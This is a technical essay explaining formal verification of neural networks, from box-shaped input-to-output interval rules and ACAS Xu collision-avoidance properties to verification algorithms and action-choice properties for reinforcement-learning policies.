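# Input-to-output interval specifications for neural networks, and their limits for agents that act over time

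## Neural networks as decision-makers, and what it means to verify one

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. The requirement is often a rule that if each input value lies in a given interval, then an output value lies in a given interval. Researchers have written such rules for image classifiers, for networks that predict how long a machine part will last, and for controllers, which choose what a machine does next. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) names ACAS Xu as the field's oldest benchmark. ACAS Xu is a controller that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, and its networks advise whether and how sharply to turn away from an intruding aircraft.

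Rules of this kind are precise, and a computer can often determine whether a network satisfies them. It is harder to say what satisfying them shows about a machine whose repeated actions change its surroundings.

### The network as a function

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit of a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Without a nonlinear activation function, each output of the network would just be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A layer with weights W and biases b maps its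 input x to ReLU(Wx + b), and the whole network is the composition of its layers, usually with no ReLU on the last. Numbers pass through the layers once, in order, with no loops and no memory of earlier inputs. Training sets the weights, after which they stay fixed and the same input always gives the same output.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, three neurons in the middle and one output:

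h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

For the input (3, 2) the middle values are 1, 2 and 0, so y = 3. For (−5, −2) they are 0, 0 and 2, so y = −2. Both times the output is the larger of the two inputs. This is true for every input, because h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂, and h₁ adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and 0 otherwise.

That network is legible because someone picked the weights. Bollig sets beside it a second network of the same shape, with untidy weights of the sort that training produces:

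h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

The second network gives 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These results are misleading, as shown below, because they suggest that this network also computes the maximum to within a small error.

### The network as a policy

Engineers can use a network to choose actions by giving it an observation and treating its outputs as scores, one for each available action. A fixed rule then selects the action with the best score. In ACAS Xu, the observation consists of five measurements of the encounter, including the distance to the intruder, the angles between the two aircraft and their speeds. The five outputs score five advisories: strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The system issues the advisory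 with the lowest score. Many other systems choose the highest, but the difference is only a convention. A function from observations to actions is called a policy, and the agent is whatever carries out the actions, such as an aircraft, a robot or a program.

A policy runs in a loop. The agent receives an observation, the network scores the actions, the agent takes the best-scoring one, the environment changes (often partly at random), and the next observation arrives. When an aircraft follows an advisory to turn left, the turn changes its distance and angle to the intruder, and the new values become the network's next inputs. An image classifier has no such loop, because its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

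Many policies come from reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected return, a sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes one standard design, the deep Q-network. Its output for each action estimates the return from taking that action now and acting well from then on. The policy is greedy, meaning it chooses the action with the highest estimate. Each estimate is already a forecast of the agent's whole future in a single number, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

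Other policies have a different origin. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, compress a very large table of rules into something small enough to execute efficiently (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). Verification starts from the finished weights and works the same way however they were produced.

### What a good average leaves open

Landers and Doryab point out that in many consequential settings even optimal performance does not justify using a system, because its safety, stability or robustness must be assured separately. Average reward and the share of successful runs, the natural measures for judging a trained agent, are therefore not enough in those settings.

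Part of the reason is that a policy can cause rare collisions and still have the higher average score. Suppose one policy earns 100 points on every run, while another earns 101 on 999 runs out of 1,000 and loses 500 on the remaining run because it causes a collision. The second policy averages about 100.4 and ranks higher. A collision penalty of 1,500 would reverse the order, but then whether the safer policy ranks higher depends on the penalty someone chose, and the average still doesn't show which situations end in a collision. A success rate has the same defect, because it measures how often a policy fails but not in which situations.

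Testers can't observe the true average, so they estimate it from a finite number of runs, which can miss rare failures. If one run in 1,000 fails, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 independent runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimate also holds only for the mix of situations the runs came from. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that a policy's actions partly determine which states it encounters, so changing the policy changes the population that testers should sample.

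Sampling is still the right method for some questions, such as when a regulator wants to know how often a system fails. It may also be the only option for systems too complex for formal proof. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, reviews methods that treat the system as a black box in a simulator and search for disturbances that make it fail, look for the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. These methods are much more effective than simply running the system and waiting for it to fail. Even so, if a search finds no failure, there may still be one that it did not reach.

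### Testing and proof

Testing evaluates a network at chosen points. The input space is effectively infinite, so nobody can check every input one at a time (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). Verification instead checks whether the output f(x) lies in a set Y for every input x in a set X.

Bollig's second network shows how such a claim can be proved. Its last line adds 0.07 to three terms, each a positive weight times a ReLU value. ReLU values are never negative, so the output is at least 0.07 for every pair of inputs. This proof covers infinitely many cases without evaluating the network. Three tests had suggested that the network computes the maximum of its two inputs, but the bound rules this out, because the maximum of two negative numbers is negative. For the input (−5, −2), the network returns 0.07, while the maximum is −2. The tests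 missed this because all three used only positive inputs.

In networks of practical size, no one can spot such an argument by eye, so programs called verifiers do the reasoning. Before a verifier can start, somebody has to state what it should prove. Albarghouthi traces program proofs back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and always returns the factorial of its input. Turing had a mathematical definition of the right answer to compare against. No such definition exists for recognizing a cat, and if one did, there would be little reason to train a network. People can instead write down particular properties that any acceptable network should have. Each property consists of a condition on the inputs, called the precondition, and a condition on the outputs, called the postcondition. For a robot's controller, Albarghouthi suggests the property that the network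 should not choose "right" in any state with an obstacle to the robot's right. He sides with those who hold that specification is harder than verification. The robot example shows why, because the rule doesn't cover obstacles ahead, speed, or anything else its author did not think to include.

Given a network and a property, a verifier can return that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown. If it finds a violation, it can supply a counterexample, which is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. For example, the pair (−5, −2) is a counterexample to the claim that the output of Bollig's second network is always within 0.5 of the larger input.

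A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time; Liu and colleagues add that any violation a complete verifier reports must be real. Neither soundness nor completeness alone makes a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete by design. They gain speed by approximating what the network can output, but the approximation is sometimes too coarse to show whether the property holds.

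Soundness in this sense is a property of an algorithm, and the program that implements it may have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once on that input, but a proof cannot be checked this way, so a wrong "holds" is the more dangerous error. The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct verdict earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, and that when tools gave conflicting verdicts, the tool reporting a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such results, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and solved 3,164 instances. Errors are therefore rare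 for the best tools, but competition results cannot assure a user that a particular verdict is correct. In the longer term, the organizers aim to require verifiers to output proofs.

A proof about a network may also fail to hold for the program that runs it, because verification algorithms mostly reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Cordeiro and colleagues count this among the field's unsolved problems, since people ultimately want to verify the running program. The discrepancy matters most when an output is very close to the limit the property sets. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues put counterexamples in a separate class if they work only when the output condition is relaxed by up to 0.0001, and did not count them as evidence against a tool that had proved the property.

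Suppose the verifier is sound, its code is correct, rounding makes no difference, and it reports that the property holds. Then the robot's network will never choose "right" when its inputs meet the precondition. Whether the robot will hit the wall also depends on whether the readings its sensors produce near a real wall all meet the precondition, and on where its next twenty moves take it. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude the safety of a policy running in a closed loop from their survey, and Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that passes a local check at every time step can still become unsafe as errors compound. The rule still matters for avoiding the wall, since a robot that turns into obstacles beside it will hit one. When, then, does a rule about one evaluation of a network also describe what the agent will do?

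## The standard form: a box of inputs implies an interval of outputs

The answer depends first on what such a rule can express. The most common kind has this standard form:

if x₀ ∈ [a₀, b₀] and x₁ ∈ [a₁, b₁] and … and xₙ ∈ [aₙ, bₙ], then yⱼ ∈ [c, d]

The x's are the network's inputs, yⱼ is one of its outputs, and the interval endpoints are constants set in advance. With two inputs, the points that meet the precondition fill a rectangle, and with three, a rectangular block. The general name for this shape in any number of dimensions is a hyperrectangle, or box for short. The rule applies to every point in the box and to none outside it.

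An input that may take any value gets its full range as its interval, and an input that must equal 5 gets [5, 5]. If only an upper limit on the output matters, the lower bound c can be −∞. A requirement on three outputs becomes three rules with the same box. But each input's interval is fixed independently of the other inputs, so no single box can express a comparison between two inputs, such as "the intruder is the faster aircraft".

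Liu and colleagues use a more general form, x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, which can express such comparisons. In their survey, X is a polytope (a region with flat faces), and Y is either a polytope or everything outside one. A box is a polytope in which each face limits a single input.

Checking such rules on networks of useful size became possible in 2017. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could handle 300 neurons in six layers, while earlier dedicated tools had managed a single layer of 10 to 20. The first test was eight queries about whether one chosen output could reach a given constant. Each query amounts to a search for a violation of a one-sided rule in standard form. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight queries, and the best general-purpose solver answered three.

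Rules in exactly this form are still in use. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark of networks that serve as database indexes, where the specification is a list of input intervals paired with output intervals. In another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, a network estimates an aircraft component's remaining working life, and some properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

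### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

Katz and colleagues took their main test case from ACAS Xu, which uses neural networks to compress a lookup table. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft electronics, while the networks need less than 3 megabytes. The networks also produce scores at every point between the table's finitely many entries. Earlier certification methods included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faults in the networks.

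Seven quantities describe an encounter. The system uses two of them, the previous advisory and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, to choose a network. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible advisories and nine values of τ from 0 to 100 seconds. The chosen network takes the other five quantities as inputs. The advisories include weak turns of 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns of 3 degrees per second.

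In both the Reluplex paper and VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for another verifier, the lowest score marks the recommended action. MathWorks' worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, multiplies the last layer by −1, so the highest score marks the recommended action and every limit on a score changes sign. Anyone who takes a property from one source and a network from another has to check first that both use the same convention.

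Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the system's own aircraft. The Reluplex appendix gives three conditions on the inputs: ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60. The remaining bounds of the box come from the full input ranges, which appear in property 7.

| Input | Full range | Property 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, distance to the intruder (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 |
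| θ, angle to the intruder (radians) | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | full range |
| ψ, intruder's heading relative to own heading (radians) | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | full range |
| v_own, own speed (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 |
| v_int, intruder's speed (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 |

For every input in this box, the score of "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500. Throughout the box, the intruder is between about 9.2 and 10 nautical miles away, in any direction and on any heading. The box makes up about 0.02% of the full input range by volume, and property 1 does not constrain the rest.

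Property 1 bounds a single score, while the other nine properties compare scores with each other. In the table below, COC stands for "clear of conflict".

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | COC score at most 1500 | Held on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | Same box as property 1 | COC score not the highest | Held on 1, violated on 35 |
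| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | COC score not the lowest | Held on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | COC score not the lowest | Held on 42 |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left | Strong right lowest | Held on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | COC lowest | Held on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn lowest | Timed out on 1 |
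| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | COC or weak left lowest | Violated on 1 |
| 9 | Near intruder, previous advisory weak right | Strong left lowest | Held on 1 |
| 10 | Far-away intruder, previous advisory strong left | COC lowest | Held on 1 |

Properties 1 and 2 cover the same box of inputs, but their results are very different. MathWorks has since verified property 1 on all 45 networks, including the four that Reluplex left unresolved, so the clear-of-conflict score never exceeds 1500 in the box. On most of the networks, however, it is still the worst of the five scores at some point in the box. The system chooses its advisory by how the scores rank, and a limit on one score does not determine its rank.

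A violation can mean that the property is too strict, not that the network is at fault. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

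Property 3 shows that a rule can be reasonable for one network and unreasonable for another. Katz and colleagues left out three networks when they tested it. The annual competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, and when MathWorks did the same, property 3 failed only on those three. These networks cover encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, is at least 60 seconds. Holding course towards an intruder straight ahead may well be acceptable then. Since τ is not an input, a reader cannot tell from the box that this condition has changed.

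Sources can even give different input bounds for a property with the same name. For property 4, the Reluplex appendix gives the intruder's speed as 700 to 800 feet per second, whereas MathWorks lists 0 to 400. A statement that "property 4 holds" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input box.

### The rule as a file

To give such a rule to a verifier, people usually write it in VNN-LIB, a text format that the annual competition adopted as its standard. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, show a query in version 1.0 of the format. In the same syntax, property 1 looks like this:

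```
; Input bounds
(assert (and (<= 55947.691 X0) (<= X0 60760.0)))
(assert (and (<= -3.141592 X1) (<= X1 3.141592)))
(assert (and (<= -3.141592 X2) (<= X2 3.141592)))
(assert (and (<= 1145.0 X3) (<= X3 1200.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X4) (<= X4 60.0)))

; Output bound
(assert (> Y0 1500.0))
```

X0 to X4 are the inputs in the order of the table above, and Y0 is the score for "clear of conflict". The network is in a separate file in ONNX format. This example uses feet, radians and feet per second for readability, but the benchmark's files contain rescaled numbers because the networks take rescaled inputs.

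The last line states the opposite of Property 1, which requires a score of at most 1500. It describes a score above 1500 because a verifier searches for violations. Any input in the box that satisfies every line of the file is a counterexample. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

Solvers report SAT (satisfiable) when they find values that meet all the constraints, and UNSAT when they prove that none exist. In the Reluplex results, SAT means that the property fails. Marzari and colleagues (2023) use SAT the same way, but Corsi and colleagues (2021) use it for a property that holds. Readers who compare results across papers need to check which meaning applies, or they will mistake proofs for violations.

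Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB has no formally defined syntax, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers have implemented incompatible variants of it. It also has no way to state whether the numbers are exact or rounded. Version 2.0, announced in Daggitt's *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), addresses both problems and allows queries about several networks at once.

### Local robustness as a special case

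Many of the competition's benchmarks concern local robustness, the requirement that small changes to a particular input leave the network's answer unchanged. Katz and colleagues define a network as δ-locally-robust at a point x if it gives the same label to every point whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. Those points fill a box centred on x, with the interval [xᵢ − δ, xᵢ + δ] for input i. If the network has one numerical output, which must change by at most ε, the postcondition is the interval [f(x) − ε, f(x) + ε], and robustness is then a rule in standard form.

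When a network scores several options, its label depends on how the scores compare, and an extra layer can express that comparison as intervals. Suppose advisory k has the lowest score at x, which makes it the network's output. The extra layer computes dⱼ = yⱼ − yₖ for each of the other four advisories. Advisory k keeps the strictly lowest score exactly when all four differences are positive, so robustness becomes four rules in standard form, each requiring one of the differences to lie in (0, ∞).

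A bound on an output can also be converted into a robustness property. To verify property 1 with a function that checks robustness, MathWorks adds a layer with two outputs. One is always 0, and the other is 1500 minus the clear-of-conflict score. Property 1 holds if the second output is always the larger.

Robustness is easy to specify because it can be specified for any data point x and any δ without knowledge of the task. For the same reason, a proof of robustness does not show that the network's answer is right. A network that gives the same wrong label everywhere in the box around x is robust there.

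Katz and colleagues tested five points on one of the ACAS Xu networks. At one point, Reluplex found an input within δ = 0.05 that changed the advisory, and proved that there was none within 0.025. At another, proving that no input within δ changed the advisory took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for δ = 0.1. The larger box is ten times wider in each of five dimensions, so it has 100,000 times the volume.

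### Interval propagation

The simplest way to prove a rule in standard form is to pass the box through the network layer by layer, keeping only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Adding the lower limits of a sum's terms gives the sum's lower limit, and the same works for the upper limits. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the two ends of an interval. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the new interval.

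Take a small network with two inputs, both in [0, 1]:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1]. The output is smallest when h₁ is smallest and h₂ is largest, which gives 0 − 1 = −1. It is largest when h₁ is largest and h₂ is smallest, which gives 2 − 0 = 2. The computed range is therefore [−1, 2].

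The true range is [0, 2]. When x₁ is at least x₂, the output equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. When x₁ is smaller, h₂ is 0 and the output equals x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative for inputs in [0, 1].

The computed range is too wide because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. An output of −1 would need h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, but h₁ is 0 only at the input (0, 0), and h₂ is 1 only at (1, 0). The method is still sound despite this widening, called overestimation, because the computed interval contains every output the network can produce. The rule therefore holds if the interval satisfies the postcondition, but it may also hold when the interval does not. For example, y ≥ −0.5 is true for this network, but [−1, 2] does not prove it.

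Splitting the box reduces the overestimation. Cut the range of x₁ at 0.5 and propagate each half separately:

| Range of x₁ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 2] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 2] |

Every input lies in one half or the other, so the output always lies in [−0.5, 2]. With n equal slices instead of two, the lower limit becomes −1/n, so ten slices are enough to prove y ≥ −0.1.

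However, no finite number of slices is enough to prove y ≥ 0, although that is also true, and cutting x₂ doesn't help either. Some of the small boxes always touch the edge where x₂ = 0. If x₁ runs from a to b on such a box, the computed lower limit is a − b, which is negative.

Splitting also takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 boxes, and halving each one three times gives 32,768. For a small color image with 3,072 pixel values, even one cut per input would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

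### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Most of the information that interval propagation loses is about how neurons depend on the same inputs. Linear relaxation keeps some of it by bounding each neuron with straight-line functions instead of constants. Consider a neuron h = ReLU(t) whose input t ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of ReLU bends at zero, but it lies below the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

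h ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

ReLU(t) lies on or above the line h = αt for any slope α between 0 and 1. If t cannot change sign, no approximation is necessary, because ReLU(t) is then either t or zero.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Only h₂ needs a relaxation. Its input runs from −1 to 1, so the upper line gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Therefore

y = h₁ − h₂ ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

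The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.5 on the box, at (0, 0). One pass with linear bounds therefore proves what interval propagation could prove only after a split.

The verifier can get the exact answer by splitting on the neuron h₂ instead of the input. When x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and y equals 2x₂. When x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ + x₂. Both expressions are at least 0 on the box, so these two cases prove y ≥ 0, which no finite number of smaller boxes could do.

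Branch-and-bound repeats these steps systematically. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the rule or if a trial input is a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the problem, either by cutting an input's interval or by fixing a neuron as active (t ≥ 0) or inactive (t ≤ 0), and treats each part in the same way. The extra condition in each part tightens the bounds on other neurons, so many of them need no split of their own. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools in the competition have converged on this combination of linear bounds and branch-and-bound, running on graphics processors. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, also uses gradient ascent to tighten its bounds.

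Reluplex avoids splits differently, by extending the simplex algorithm, which solves systems of linear inequalities, to let ReLU constraints be temporarily false during the search. The paper illustrates this with an example that needs no splits. The network's output equals its input on [0, 1], and the query is whether any input in [0, 1] gives an output in [0.5, 1]. All values start at 0, so the output is too low. Reluplex sets the output to 0.5, which breaks the equation for the last layer, and repairs that by raising the value of a hidden neuron to 0.5. The neuron's output then no longer matches its input, so Reluplex raises the input as well. It continues making corrections back through the network until the network's input is 0.5 and all the constraints hold.

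In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex split on a neuron only after five such repairs had failed to settle it. After splits on about 10% of the neurons, tighter bounds often settled all the rest. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

### Why some cases remain hard

With 300 neurons that could each be active or inactive, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifying real networks requires checking far fewer, but Katz and colleagues proved that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm by running the network once, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to confirm.

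The proof starts from a known hard problem called 3-SAT. It consists of a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes all the clauses true at once. To turn this into a network, let an input xⱼ stand for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let "not xⱼ" be 1 − xⱼ. If Sᵢ is the sum of the three terms in clause i, then

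cᵢ = 1 − ReLU(1 − Sᵢ)

is 1 when at least one term is true and 0 when none is.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning as true or false. One way to exclude them is a penalty for each variable:

gⱼ = xⱼ − ReLU(2xⱼ − 1)

This is 0 when xⱼ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let the network's single output z be the sum of all the cᵢ minus the sum of all the gⱼ. With m clauses, z cannot exceed m, because no cᵢ exceeds 1. It reaches m only if every clause is true and every input is 0 or 1. The rule "if every input lies in [0, 1], then z < m" therefore fails exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

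This rule is already in standard form, with one output and the simplest possible box, and the network needs only one hidden layer, so the problem remains hard even for interval specifications on shallow networks. Unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no algorithm can check all such rules in time polynomial in the size of the network. This is a worst-case result and does not predict how long checking a particular network will take. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark uses the construction to encode 50 random formulas that have a solution and 50 that have none, so the organizers know the right verdicts beforehand and can catch verifiers that get them wrong.

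### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the final result. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same network.

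Rounding affects the verifier as well. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivot steps and recomputed the system of equations when the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They write that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness. Their results about ACAS Xu are therefore strong evidence, but not mathematical proofs.

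In the 2025 competition, the organizers found some counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it came within 10⁻⁶ of a violation. Across six of the seven tools, the number of results that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample was 7 with no tolerance and 58 with it. These counts exclude SobolBox, which relies on sampling and can report that a property holds without proving it. Some verdicts therefore depend on margins as small as the rounding error, although differences of a millionth are unlikely to matter to an aircraft.

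A practical remedy is to prove a slightly stricter limit than necessary. If a verifier shows that a score is at most 1499, the limit of 1500 also holds on any machine whose total error is below 1. This requires a reliable bound on the error, both in the verifier and in the deployed network. Some tools account for rounding themselves. PyRAT, which came third in 2025, computes bounds that its developers describe as sound for floating-point arithmetic.

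### How large a network verifiers can handle

In 2017, Reluplex took 394,517 seconds to prove property 1 on 41 networks, an average of about 2.7 hours each. The 2025 competition had 186 ACAS Xu instances, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit of 116 seconds.

Seven tools completed that competition, which had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 in an extended track. With no tolerance for rounding, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in the regular track, 1,493 by proving the property and 1,082 by finding a counterexample. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 with a higher total, but the benchmarks change each year, so the difference does not measure how much the tools improved.

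The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, was in the extended track, but its inclusion does not mean that any tool solved all of its instances.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because it doesn't reflect the size of the box. Some VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel vary. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and a third, for indoor robots, covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimeter. But property 7 of ACAS Xu covers the full range of all five inputs, and Reluplex timed out on it with a network of only 300 neurons.

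## Specifying which action is chosen

A limit on one score, such as property 1 of ACAS Xu, does not determine which action the agent takes. The limit can also be violated without changing the agent's choice, since adding 2,000 to all five outputs could break property 1 but would leave every advisory the same. A rule about the agent's choice therefore has to compare scores with each other.

### The decision property

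Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, keep the box of the standard form and replace the output interval with a comparison:

if x₀ ∈ [a₀, b₀] and … and xₙ ∈ [aₙ, bₙ], then yᵢ < yⱼ

This is a decision property. The agents take the action with the highest score, so a network that satisfies the rule never chooses action i for inputs in the box, because action j always scores higher. The examples below use the same convention. ACAS Xu takes the action with the lowest score, so every comparison is reversed.

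Their simplest test case is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The network has four inputs and two actions, push left (y₀) and push right (y₁). With every input rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one rule is:

if cart position ∈ [0.2, 0.8], cart velocity ∈ [0.4, 0.6], pole angle ∈ (0.7, 1] and pole velocity ∈ [0.5, 1], then y₀ < y₁

Before rescaling, the angle runs from −0.24 to 0.24 radians, so the box covers poles that lean more than about 5.5 degrees to the right and are not swinging back. The cart must then push right to get back under the pole. A mirror-image rule covers poles that lean left.

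The paper's verbal summary describes the cart pushing opposite to the direction the pole is falling. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, 2023) describes a similar rule in which the cart must move in the direction the pole is falling, and the original paper's formula matches this description. A verifier uses the formula, so the error in the summary does not affect the result, but it can mislead readers about what the verifier proved.

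### "Always" and "never"

With two actions, "always push right" and "never push left" are the same rule, but they differ when there are three or more. "Always A" requires A's score to exceed every other score, whereas "never A" only requires some other score to exceed A's.

Corsi and his co-authors used both kinds for the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its network chooses between turning left, going straight and turning right. In 2020 they wrote "always" rules. For example, if one obstacle is too close on the left and another is in front, the robot must turn right, wherever the target is. A year later, *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, used a "never" rule, which forbids turning left if an obstacle is close on the left. The robot can still go straight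 or turn right, so the rule is reasonable in many more situations.

An "always choose A" rule is a list of decision properties, one for each competing action. A "never choose A" rule can hold even when no single decision property does, because the action that beats A may differ from one part of the box to another. Suppose three actions have the scores 0.4, x and 1 − x, for x in [0, 1]. The agent never chooses the first action, since the larger of x and 1 − x is always at least 0.5. But x is below 0.4 at one end of the box and 1 − x is at the other, so neither competitor beats the first action across the whole box.

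The difference can be hard to see in the notation. Corsi and colleagues also tested a robot arm whose network has 12 outputs, one for each direction in which each of six joints can rotate. When the first joint is at its left limit, the arm must not rotate it further left, which they write as y₀ < [y₁, …, y₁₁]. The formula seems to require y₀ to be the lowest of all 12 scores. But according to their explanation, y₀ only has to be lower than at least one of the others, which is enough to stop the agent from choosing that rotation.

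### What the verifier searches for

Negating a rule for the verifier swaps "and" with "or":

| Rule | Holds at an input if | Fails at an input if |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | A beats B and A beats C and … | B scores at least as high as A, or C does, or … |
| Never A | B beats A or C beats A or … | A scores at least as high as B and as C and … |

A tie counts as a violation of either rule. This is the cautious choice, because the action taken depends on how the program breaks the tie.

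Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. If y₀ is the score for "forward" and y₁ and y₂ are the scores for the two turns, the requirement is max(y₁, y₂) > y₀. In VNN-LIB, the output part of the query is:

```
(assert (>= Y0 Y1))
(assert (>= Y0 Y2))
```

Separate assertions together mean "and". For the rule "always drive forward", the output part would be:

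```
(assert (or (>= Y1 Y0) (>= Y2 Y0)))
```

According to *Verifying a specification*, in the documentation for the specification language Vehicle, verifiers' query formats often lack "or", in which case one property has to be split into several queries. With five actions, an "always" rule takes four queries of one comparison each and holds only if none yields a counterexample. A "never" rule takes one query with four comparisons.

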